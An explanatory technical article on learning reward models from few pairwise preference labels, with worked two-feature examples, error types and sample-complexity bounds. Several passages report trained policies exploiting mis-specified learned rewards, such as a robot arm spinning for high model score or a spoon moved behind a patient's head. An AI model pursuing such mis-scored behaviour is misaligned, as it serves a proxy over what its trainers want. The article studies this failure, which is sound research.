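# Reward models learned from few human preference labels, and their errors early in training

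## How a reward is learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a number called the reward measures how well it did, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that it gets more reward. An Atari game has a score built into its rules, but nobody has a formula for a natural gait or a helpful answer. People can still compare two attempts and choose the better one. Preference-based reinforcement learning fits a function, called the reward model, to a collection of these choices, and then trains the system on the scores the function assigns. For language models, this technique is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

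Each comparison needs a person's attention, so the dataset is often small. A reward model trained on few comparisons gives some behaviours the wrong score, and a system that searches for high scores is likely to find the ones it scores too high.

Walker is a convenient example. It is a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane, and it belongs to the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of physics tasks. At each time step, the simulator outputs the robot's *state*, 24 numbers that cover body orientations, torso height and joint velocities, according to *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026). The *policy*, in practice a neural network, turns this state into an *action*, which consists of six joint torques. Each action value ranges from −1 to 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, according to *RLZero* (2024). Walker also comes with a hand-written reward, which in the walking task combines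 a term for an upright torso with a term for forward speed, as *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes. Preference-based training withholds that reward, so the policy has to learn from a trainer's comparisons of pairs of short clips.

Each clip shows a *segment*, a stretch of consecutive states and actions. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for this kind of training, uses segments of 50 steps on Walker, so each segment contains 1,500 numbers. The pair of clips is a *query*, and the trainer's answer is a *preference label*, or label for short.

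Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the method its present form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, and trained them on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. The closest earlier work had used only small problems and hand-designed features. Christiano and his co-authors told contractors to pick the clip in which "better things happen". For a two-legged walker much like the one above, the better clip was the one where the robot's centre moved to the right or, if the clips roughly tied on that, where the centre was higher.

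### From a choice to a score

A label names a winner. Getting from there to a score for every step takes an assumption about how scores give rise to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that the trainer prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^2$ as

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

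where $\hat r$ is the reward model and $s^i_t$ and $a^i_t$ are the state and action at step $t$ of segment $i$. If $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ stand for the two sums, the right-hand side simplifies to $1/(1 + e^{-(\hat R_1 - \hat R_2)})$, the logistic function of the difference in total reward.

If the first segment's total reward is 1 higher than the second's, the predicted chance that the trainer prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. Equal totals give 0.50, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

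The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two segments' total rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes no prediction. The labels therefore don't determine the reward's zero point, and implementations set it by convention. Each label also provides information only about the totals. If the totals differ by 1 over 50 steps, a single label is not enough to determine whether the difference comes from 0.02 at each step or from one good step and 49 neutral ones.

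Fitting the model means choosing the network's weights so that its predicted probabilities agree with the labels. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, a sum over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of labelled pairs:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)\in \mathcal{D}} \Big( \mu(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big)$$

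Here $\mu(1)$ is 1 and $\mu(2)$ is 0 if the trainer chose the first segment, the reverse if the trainer chose the second, and both are ½ for a tie. In the example above, a label for the first segment adds 0.31 to the loss and a label for the second adds 1.31. When the trainer chooses a segment, the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap between the totals equals the probability the model had given to the other segment. A label for the first segment therefore widens the gap with a gradient of 0.27, while a label for the second narrows it with a gradient of 0.73. Labels to which the model had given a low probability therefore change it most, whether or not they are correct.

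The loss on a single decisive label keeps falling as the gap widens, but never reaches zero. An unconstrained model fitted to a small dataset can therefore inflate its scores greatly, so implementations add constraints. Christiano's team penalise large weights. They also assume that one answer in ten is random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the choice is clear. This assumption lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues limit each step's score to the range from −1 to 1.

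### The online loop

Labelling and training alternate. On Walker, with the settings of *B-Pref* and a budget of 1,000 labels, one round runs as follows.

1. The current policy controls the robot for 20,000 steps, or twenty episodes, and the program stores every state and action.
2. The program cuts the stored behaviour into segments and picks 100 pairs, at random or by some estimate of how informative they will be.
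3. The trainer labels each pair.
4. The program refits the reward model to all the labels so far, old and new.
5. The refitted model scores the robot's behaviour, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total score.
6. The changed policy produces new behaviour, from which the program draws the next queries.

The label budget runs out after ten such sessions, and the policy continues training with the last reward model. In the 2017 version, acting, labelling and fitting ran in parallel instead of in turns. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) added a step that makes better use of the labels. After every refit, it rescores all the old experience, because its learning algorithm reuses that experience and the old scores came from outdated reward models.

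Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they tried the simpler method of collecting all the labels at the start. As the policy improved, it reached situations that the early queries had not contained, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they kept up endless volleys.

Reward models for language models are mostly trained on comparisons collected before reinforcement learning begins. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written, then fitted a reward model to contractors' rankings of outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and then trained the policy on the reward model's scores. The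 last two steps can be repeated, but most of the comparisons came from the imitation-trained models, before any reinforcement learning. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) calls most existing implementations offline in this sense. Claude and the Llama series are exceptions according to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), which lists them among the systems that have been trained in rounds, with new comparisons from each updated policy.

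For text, how much the timing of the labels matters seems to depend on the task. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers preferred summaries from a policy trained with online labels to those from its offline counterpart 71% of the time, but the offline version did about as well at continuing a text in a given style. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that its online algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. The algorithm also models its own uncertainty and uses it to choose queries, so timing alone does not account for the tenfold reduction in labels.

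The starting policy probably explains much of the difference between robots and text. A language model can already write coherent paragraphs when reinforcement learning begins, so its first labelled outputs are fairly close to its final behaviour, whereas Walker's first policy only flails.

### Scarce labels and scripted teachers

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information (Zhou and Biyik, 2026, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*). Seven hundred labels therefore carry less than 90 bytes, while a reward model of the size used in *B-Pref* has more than 70,000 adjustable weights on Walker. Contractors in the 2017 experiments needed three to five seconds to answer an average query, so 700 answers took 35 minutes to an hour.

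Giving 1,000 labels at four seconds each takes a person about an hour. Results vary from run to run, however, so a research paper needs many repetitions, and ten such runs take about eleven hours of labelling for one curve in one graph. Most studies therefore use a scripted teacher, a program that answers queries from a known reward function. For Walker, it adds up the benchmark's own reward over each segment and picks the segment with the larger total. Researchers can then also check the finished policy against the reward that generated the labels. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most preference research in robotics still works this way because of cost, and uses real people mainly for qualitative demonstrations.

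A scripted teacher that never errs is useful for studying small datasets because it separates the effect of having too few labels from the effect of having wrong ones. But it leaves out much of what people do. *B-Pref* simulates some of this behavior with teachers that each have one flaw. One chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, another flips one answer in ten, and others declare ties or skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything worthwhile. A short-sighted teacher discounts earlier steps so steeply that the first step of a 50-step segment has less than a hundredth of the last step's weight.

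Scripted teachers also differ from human ones in ways that are harder to script. A scripted teacher can use quantities that no viewer can see, such as joint torques, so Christiano's team removed the torque penalties from their benchmark rewards. The benchmark reward may also differ from what people want. In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues found that Walker, trained directly on its hand-written reward, reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. With 200 labels from a human trainer, it walked on two. A scripted teacher using the hand-written reward would not have penalized the one-legged gait.

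*Residual Reward Models* (2025) shows a similar gap with five volunteers. The interface printed each segment's true total reward above the clip as a tiebreaker. In the kind of comparison the study illustrates, most volunteers still chose the segment with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. If the printed totals influenced the volunteers at all, they would have made them more likely to choose the higher total, which is the scripted answer.

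People also probably do not judge a clip by summing rewards over its steps. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trained people to follow either that rule or one based on regret, meaning how far the robot's choices fall short of the best ones available. The training made their labels fit the intended rule better. Rewards learned from people trained on the regret rule led to near-optimal behaviour more often than rewards learned from untrained people, but training on the summing rule gave comparatively poor results. People disagree with each other too, and a single reward function cannot represent their differences. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) gives each of its scripted users separate weights on three features of behaviour and adds random mistakes.

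Direct comparisons suggest that these simplifications have a moderate effect overall, though the evidence is thin. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as scripted ones on most robot tasks. Human labels did better on Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions told people to favour an upright stance. Each of their results with human labels comes from a single run. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average scores over seven datasets of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. On one of the two walking datasets, however, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8, a larger fall than the "slight performance drop" the paper describes.

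### Small budgets and first rounds

The number of labels per run varies with the task and with who gives them.

| Task | Teacher | Labels per run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | People | 700 | Christiano and colleagues |
| Simulated robots | Script | 350–1,400 | Christiano and colleagues |
| Atari games | People | 5,500 | Christiano and colleagues |
| New robot behaviours | People | 50–200 | Lee and colleagues, *PEBBLE* |
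| Walking and running robots | Script | 400–1,400 | Lee and colleagues, *PEBBLE* |
| Walking robots | Script | 500–2,000 | Lee and colleagues, *B-Pref* |
| Robot arms | Script | 10,000–20,000 | Lee and colleagues, *B-Pref* |

In control tasks, "few" means tens to hundreds of labels, occasionally a thousand or two. Robot arms are the exception, with 10,000 labels, which would take a person about eleven hours at four seconds each. Some behaviours now take fewer labels to learn. Hopper, a one-legged robot, needed 900 to learn a backflip in 2017 and 50 in the *PEBBLE* experiments, and the researchers gave the labels themselves both times. Language-model datasets are 10 to 100 times larger, but they also have to cover more varied behaviour.

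"Early" refers to the first few rounds of the loop. With 1,000 labels on the *B-Pref* schedule, the policy starts to train on a reward model fitted to 100 answers, and it trains for 20,000 steps before the next 100 arrive. The first answers compare clips from a policy that is close to random. Such a policy visits few kinds of state and does nothing coherent, as Lee and colleagues observe in *PEBBLE*, so its clips are hard to judge and the labels carry little information. In Walker, the trainer has to say which of two falls was better. Neither clip contains a stride, and the answer has little bearing on what a good stride would be.

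To fix this, they let the policy seek out unfamiliar states for 10,000 steps before the first query, so the first clips are varied, though the behaviour in them is still aimless. Christiano's team instead collected many of its labels at the start. On the robot tasks, 175 of the 700 comparisons came from an untrained policy, and the rate of labelling then declined, reaching half its initial value after two million time steps. *B-Pref* compared schedules whose first sessions were twice or half the usual size and found no large difference in most environments.

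On Atari, the 2017 team collected 500 comparisons from an untrained policy and trained the reward model on them for 200 passes before the policy began to train on the model's scores. They did this to reduce the risk that the policy would learn something bad from an untrained reward model and never recover.

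## What is wrong with an early reward model

A reward model fitted to its first hundred labels is usually wrong for several reasons at once. At least four kinds of error respond differently to more labels, though all of them are often called "noise" or "bias". *Random variation* comes from chance in which queries the program drew and how the trainer answered them, so a different hundred labels would have given a different model. *Systematic error* comes from the fitting method or its assumptions, and it remains after averaging the models fitted to many such datasets. *Non-identification* means that several reward functions fit the labels equally well, so the choice between them depends on something other than the labels. *Label noise* consists of answers that contradict the trainer's own preference, usually because of a slip or haste.

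### Two features and one label

A reward model with two weights is enough to show all four. Suppose each Walker clip has two features, how far the robot travels ($x_1$) and how high it lifts its knee ($x_2$). The model's score for a clip is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. The trainer cares only about distance, so the true weights are (1, 0).

The trainer sees two clips whose features differ by (1, 1) and prefers the one with more of both. The true gap in reward is 1, so under the Bradley–Terry model this answer had a probability of 0.73. Fitting with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, means minimising

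$$\log\left(1+e^{-(w_1+w_2)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(w_1^2+w_2^2\right)$$

The label affects only the sum of the two weights. For any given sum, the penalty is smallest when the weights are equal, so the fit makes them equal. With $\lambda = 0.1$, both are 1.06.

The model then scores two new clips. In the first, with features (0, 3), the robot stands still and lifts its knee high. In the second, with features (1, 0), it walks. The model scores them 3.19 and 1.06, although their true rewards are 0 and 1. It therefore predicts that the trainer will prefer the knee-lifting clip with probability 0.89, but the true probability is 0.27. A different $\lambda$ changes the size of the scores but not their order.

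The label was correct. Weights of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) all give it the same probability, and the model learned (0.5, 0.5) because those weights have the lowest penalty.

### A second label

A query with difference (1, −1) separates the two features, because one clip has more distance and the other more knee height. The true reward gap is again 1. The trainer prefers the clip with more distance with probability 0.73, in which case the fit puts all the weight on distance. With probability 0.27, the trainer prefers the other clip, and the fit puts all the weight on knee height.

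The answer to the (1, 1) query could also have gone the other way. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the possible outcomes are:

| Preferred difference, (1, 1) query | Preferred difference, (1, −1) query | Probability | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0.53 | (2.13, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 0.20 | (0, 2.13) |
| (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | 0.20 | (0, −2.13) |
| (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 0.07 | (−2.13, 0) |

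The average of these fits, weighted by their probabilities, is (0.98, 0), which is almost exactly the true reward. But no single pair of labels gives a model close to the true reward, and nearly half of the time the model puts no positive weight on distance. These errors are random variation, since they nearly cancel in the average. With only the (1, 1) query, the average over both possible answers is (0.49, 0.49), so averaging does not remove the weight on knee height.

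Under the Bradley–Terry model, a trainer comparing two clips whose rewards differ by one unit prefers the lower-reward clip with probability 0.27. The model assumes that a trainer might choose either clip when they are this close, so these answers are not label noise in the strict sense.

### What more labels cure

Unlimited labels lead to different weights depending on what else is wrong.

| Labels and fitting method | Weights with unlimited labels |
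|---|---|
| Both queries, no lasting penalty | (1, 0) |
| Both queries, penalty of 0.1 on the average loss | (0.68, 0) |
| Only the (1, 1) query, weights started at zero | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Both queries, one answer in ten flipped | (0.78, 0) |

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives the standard result for a finite set of options compared at fixed frequencies, which is that random variation averages out and the fitted rewards converge to the true ones as labels accumulate. But a large dataset can still have too few labels for some comparisons. In the paper's example, one option has a reward of 1 and two others have 0. The dataset compares the good option with one poor option 1,000 times and with the other only once. With probability 0.27, that single label favours the poor option, and an unpenalised fit then gives that option an infinitely higher reward than the good one.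 For any dataset size over 500, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao construct a problem of this kind where the fit fails badly at least 9% of the time.

Whether systematic error shrinks with more labels depends on its source. If the penalty keeps the same weight relative to the average loss, the task weight settles at 0.68. This is harmless here because the clips are still ranked correctly. If the penalty instead stays fixed as the data grow, it loses its influence. Error from a wrong assumption about how people choose is more persistent. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, simulated preferences that no set of scores can reproduce exactly. Between 128 and 131,072 labels, the average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. In a matching simulation where the Bradley–Terry model held,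 it fell from 6.9 to 2.8. The fitted scores approached the same target in both simulations, so in the first, extra labels could only bring the model to the nearest Bradley–Terry approximation.

A fitting method that ignores label noise wrongly assumes there is none, so it underestimates the reward gap between clips. If one answer in ten is reversed, a trainer who chooses the better of two clips 73% of the time appears to choose it 68% of the time, and the fitted gap shrinks from 1 to 0.78. A true gap of 5 shrinks to 2.1. The order of the two clips stays correct because the better one still wins most of the time. But a small dataset may have only one answer per query, and then a reversed answer reverses the order.

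More answers to the same query do not resolve non-identification. A million answers to the (1, 1) query determine only that the two weights add up to 1, and (0, 3) still outscores (1, 0). A few dozen answers to the (1, −1) query would very probably be enough to determine which of the two should score higher.

Some ambiguity remains even when the labels cover every possible query. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited comparisons. They treat the ambiguity as harmless if all of these functions lead to the same result. Potential shaping is one harmless case. It assigns a number, the potential, to every state, and adds to each step's reward the discounted potential of the state the robot reaches minus the potential of the state it leaves.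 Over a whole episode these additions cancel except for the potential of the starting state, so the same policies stay optimal. Comparisons of whole episodes cannot detect the change if all starting states have the same potential.

Skalse and his co-authors prove that Bradley–Terry choices between shorter clips determine the reward of every possible step. Their proof allows clips of any length, including empty ones, but preference-based training normally compares clips of equal length, which leaves a constant added to every step's reward undetermined.

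With unlimited labels, a scripted teacher that never errs provides less information than a trainer whose answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. How often the trainer picks the worse clip shows how much the two clips differ in value, whereas the scripted teacher's answers show only which is better. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3. An even gamble between the first and last is worth 1.5, which is better than a certain 1. If the outcomes are instead worth 0, 1 and 1.5, their order is the same, but the gamble is worth only 0.75 and the certain 1 is better. The order alone may therefore not determine the best policy when actions have uncertain results.

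*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive dataset would be enough to learn a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. The problem with an early reward model is usually missing data rather than a lack of identifiability. People have not yet been asked the queries that would distinguish its candidate rewards.

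### Scores that keep growing

Without weight decay, the loss on the single (1, 1) label keeps falling as the sum of the weights rises, so no finite weights maximize the likelihood. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) traces the problem to the form of the label. The usual loss sets a target probability of 1 for every winner, even one that barely wins, and the model can reach that target only if the difference in reward is infinite.

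The same happens with any number of labels that the model can fit perfectly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, fitting a linear reward is logistic regression on feature differences. If the weights give every preferred clip the higher reward, doubling them doubles every reward gap and lowers the loss.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a linear model is trained in this situation with ordinary gradient descent, its weights grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin solution, which is the smallest set of weights that puts every preferred option at least 1 ahead. For the (1, 1) label, that solution is (0.5, 0.5). Adding a (1, −1) label changes it to (1, 0), or to (0, 1) if the trainer answers that query the other way. In this example, removing weight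 decay changes the size of the weights but not their direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, likewise explains that the data give meaning to the direction of the weights but not to their scale.

The scale determines how confident the model's predictions are. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent on the (1, 1) label raises the predicted probability of that label to 95% after about 100 steps, 99% after about 500 and 99.9% after about 5,000, while the true probability is 73%. The predicted probability that (0, 3) beats (1, 0) rises through the same values, although the true probability is 27%. No label covers these two clips, and longer training increases the error in the prediction about them.

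It is probably normal for an early reward model to fit its labels perfectly. A network with 70,000 weights can easily fit 100 answers, and the same pair of clips seldom appears twice with opposite answers. With an error-free scripted teacher, adding labels never stops the growth, because the true reward fits all of them.

The usual constraints only partly limit the gap between two segments' total scores. *B-Pref* limits each step's score, but the totals of two 50-step segments can still differ by 100, far more than is necessary for a near-certain prediction. Christiano and colleagues allow for random answers, which caps the predicted probability but not the gap. Without their weight penalty, the gap still has no finite optimum.

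Stopping training early also helps. Zhu and colleagues show that after one gradient step from equal scores, each option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses, so the score of an option compared only once cannot move far. They also trained language reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters on labels simulated by a larger model. The loss on held-out comparisons began to rise after one or two passes through the data.

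*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proposes a regulariser that guarantees a finite optimum, and presents this as a guarantee against over-optimisation, where training on the model's scores lowers the true reward. A finite optimum stops the scores from growing without bound, but it can't ensure that they rank clips correctly. In the two-feature example, weight decay also gives a finite optimum, and the model still ranks the knee-lifting clip above the walking one.

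### The same labels from different starting weights

A neural network starts from random weights set by a seed. When the labels leave part of the reward undetermined, the fitted model still depends partly on those initial weights.

Suppose two programs train the two-feature model on the (1, 1) label, one starting from weights (1, −1) and the other from (−1, 1). Each gradient step adds equally to both weights. After about 100 steps, the first model has weights (2.47, 0.47) and the second has (0.47, 2.47). Both give the label a probability of 95%. The first correctly ranks (1, 0) above (0, 3), while the second ranks (0, 3) higher by almost 7 points. Soudry's theorem implies that the effect of the starting weights eventually becomes negligible, but only logarithmically.

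Verma and Kambhampati (2023), in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, found that PEBBLE's performance on small grid worlds varied with the reward model's initial scores. The agent starts in the top left corner, and a scripted teacher prefers paths closer to the bottom right. Standard methods draw the network's initial weights uniformly from some range, but the resulting scores are uneven across the grid, with peaks at arbitrary squares. The agent did much better when these peaks happened to lie near the goal.

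Verma and Kambhampati connect this to degenerate solutions, a term they use for two things. The first is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. This is a known difficulty in learning rewards from demonstrations, but it is less relevant to comparisons, because a model with equal scores predicts 50% for every query and fits decisive labels poorly. The second is that very different reward functions can fit the same few labels and lead to different policies. The two-feature example matches this second meaning, and they expect the problem to get worse as the number of queries falls.

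They apply their remedy before the first label. The agent explores for 15 episodes, as PEBBLE already requires, and the program then trains the reward model once to give every visited state the same non-zero score, 0.4 in their example. This needs no extra human labels. On a 7×7 grid, the method gave better average results than four other initialisations. Its results also varied less between runs than those of the others, except for setting every weight to zero, which performed poorly. On a 15×15 grid, it beat the one standard method they compared it with.

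The evidence is slight because the 7×7 averages cover three runs each and both tests use grids with the same simple goal. Even if the result holds for robots, the method removes an arbitrary preference without adding a correct one. The equivalent in the two-feature model is to start the weights at zero. Every run then reaches the same weights of (1.47, 1.47), with (0, 3) still ahead. Verma and Kambhampati also suggest that level scores let the agent explore more widely and so produce more varied clips for the first queries.

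Reward models built from large language models also differ from one training run to the next. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and found that the variance of their scores for the same answer averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers also varied substantially, so the models differed by more than a constant. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), 25 reward models performed about equally well on data like their training data but diverged on other data. Models that started from different pretrained networks agreed least.

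### Why held-out accuracy can mislead

The usual check on a reward model is to set some comparisons aside and count how many it predicts correctly. These comparisons normally come from the same behaviour as the training labels, so they leave out the same kinds of behaviour.

The model with equal weights on distance and knee height passes this check. It orders a pair correctly whenever the clips differ more in distance than in knee height. If an early policy never lifts its knee much, held-out accuracy is 100%, because the test set contains no pairs like (0, 3) and (1, 0), which the model orders incorrectly.

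*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) found the same pattern on simulated robots. In the Reacher task, a jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. The reward model predicted 96.6% of held-out comparisons correctly. When trained on this model's scores, the arm folded up and spun. The model gave this behaviour an average score of 45.0, although its true reward was −42.7. A policy trained on the true reward got only 3.4 from the model, although its true reward was higher, at −5.6.

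Reacher's true reward does not depend on joint speed, but the two were slightly correlated in the training data, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. A spinning arm reaches speeds far outside that data, where even a small weight produces a large score. In a feeding task, the model had the relevant feature but used it wrongly. Nearly all the training behaviour approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward a lower signed distance instead of a lower absolute distance. It scored moving the spoon behind the patient's head higher than feeding, despite a held-out accuracy of 97.6%.

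These models had 52,326 labels each, so a small label count was not the cause. But 52,326 is exactly the number of pairs that 324 episodes can form. If the dataset was built by pairing every episode with every other, the labels compare behaviour from only 324 episodes.

Held-out accuracy was also a poor guide to policy behaviour when Tien and colleagues simulated imperfect labellers. A reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. They also found that rewards learned from imperfect labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect labels on the training behaviour, but further from it on the behaviour that the policies went on to produce.

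Pukdee and colleagues propose a number that could reveal the problem in advance. Their connectivity degree is

$$\lambda_{\text{conn}}=\inf_{f,g}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled pairs}}\left[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\right]}{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{test}}(f-g)}$$

where $f$ and $g$ are any two reward functions the model could represent, and $\Delta f$ is the gap that $f$ assigns to a pair. The value is close to zero if two such functions can agree on nearly all the labelled pairs and still disagree about the test behaviour. With only the (1, 1) query it is exactly zero, since weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) assign that pair the same gap. If the (1, −1) query appears equally often, it rises to 1, assuming test features that vary independently with a variance of 1.

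They tried the measure on four public collections of language-model preferences. For each one, they trained a simple reward model on 10,000 comparisons and tested it on data from UltraFeedback, one of the four.

| Training data | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Average score gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
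| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

SHP gave better accuracy than the two safety-oriented datasets despite its smaller score gaps, which fits the theory. But connectivity alone does not rank the datasets correctly. PKU-SafeRLHF has the lowest connectivity but not the lowest accuracy, and UltraFeedback gave better accuracy than SHP. Calculating connectivity also requires a sample of the behaviour on which the model will be tested, and early in training the policy has not yet produced that behaviour.

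## Why more input dimensions need more labels

With two features, the reward model needed two different queries before the labels could separate the effect of distance from that of knee height. With 30 features, it needs at least 30 different queries, each answered several times, because a trainer sometimes prefers the clip with the lower reward. In statistical theory, the number of labels a linear reward model needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of features, but this holds only loosely for neural networks.

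### Preference fitting as regression

A linear reward model describes each step by $d$ numbers, the feature vector $\phi(s,a)$, and gives the step a reward of $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, where $\theta$ holds one weight per feature. The number $d$ is the ambient dimension. A segment's total reward is $\theta$ times the sum of its feature vectors, so the prediction for query $i$ depends only on the difference between two sums:

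$$x_i=\sum_t \phi(s^1_t,a^1_t)-\sum_t \phi(s^2_t,a^2_t)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, fitting $\theta$ is logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with $x_i$ as the input and the label as the outcome. The $n$ differences are the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $X$.

Longer segments do not add parameters to fit. For example, a linear reward on Walker's 24 state values and six torques has 30 weights for segments of any length.

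Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that the maximum-likelihood weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\hat\theta\cdot x_i-\theta^*\cdot x_i\right)^2}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\theta^*$ holds the true weights and $C$ depends on the range of the rewards but not on $d$ or $n$. The left-hand side is the typical error in the predicted reward gap, averaged over the queries that the trainer answered. Certainty is cheap by comparison with features: going from 90% to 99% adds 2.3 to the numerator, about as much as two extra features.

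Squaring the bound and ignoring the constants gives $d/n$. With 50 labels, this is 0.2 for ten features and 20 for 1,000 features. A bound of 20 on the squared error is useless as a guarantee, because if the true gaps are around 1, a model that predicts a gap of zero for every query has a squared error of about 1. Getting back to 0.2 with 1,000 features takes 5,000 labels.

The constants matter for setting a label budget. When the trainer's answers are close to evenly split, the large-sample formula for logistic regression gives a squared error of $4d/n$ in the estimated reward gap, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of labels. With ten features and 50 labels, the typical error is about 0.9, and the true gap may be only 1.

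### Where the rate comes from

In the simplest case, each query changes one feature by one unit, and the $n$ labels are divided evenly among the $d$ features, so each feature gets $n/d$ labels. If $m$ answers are split nearly evenly between two options, the estimated reward gap between the options has a variance of about $4/m$. Substituting $m=n/d$ gives a variance of about $4d/n$.

For arbitrary features, the proof of the upper bound starts with the slope of the loss at the true weights, which would be zero with unlimited labels. With $n$ labels, the slope is an average of $n$ random terms, so it has noise of order $1/\sqrt n$ in each of $d$ directions, or $\sqrt{d/n}$ in total. Because the loss curves upward at some minimum rate, this noise can move its lowest point away from the true weights by at most a distance proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$.

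No other fitting method can do much better in the worst case. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) proved matching upper and lower bounds of order $d/n$ for $d$ items with one score each, and Zhu's team extended the upper bound to general features. The lower bound rests on a counting argument. In $d$ dimensions, there is a set of candidate weight vectors whose number grows exponentially with $d$, and any two of them predict gaps that differ by about $\varepsilon$ on a typical query. One label gives information of order $\varepsilon^2$ about which candidate is the true one, and identifying it takes information of order $d$. If $n\varepsilon^2$ is much smaller than $d$, any method will often pick the wrong candidate and be off by about $\varepsilon$.

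A numerical rating can carry more than the one bit a comparison gives, but Shah and colleagues show that the error of a reward learned from ratings depends on $d$ and $n$ in the same way, with a different constant. Assumptions about the reward help more. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) reduces the error rate to $k\log(d/k)/n$ if only $k$ of the features matter.

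### Directions that no label measures

The bound limits the error only on the sampled comparisons. With 50 labels and 1,000 features, $X$ has 50 rows, so the weights can change in at least 950 independent directions without affecting the prediction for any sampled comparison. Mistakes in those directions add nothing to the measured error.

This also means that the figure of 20 was too high for the sampled queries. In the lower bound of Yao and colleagues, the dimension enters through the rank of $X$, the number of independent directions that the queries cover. Here the rank is at most 50, so the relevant ratio is at most 1. But the figure understates the error in the remaining directions, where weight decay sets the model's weights to zero. If the true weight vector points in a random direction, 50 of 1,000 dimensions contain on average 5% of its squared length, and the model loses the other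 95% however carefully the trainer answers.

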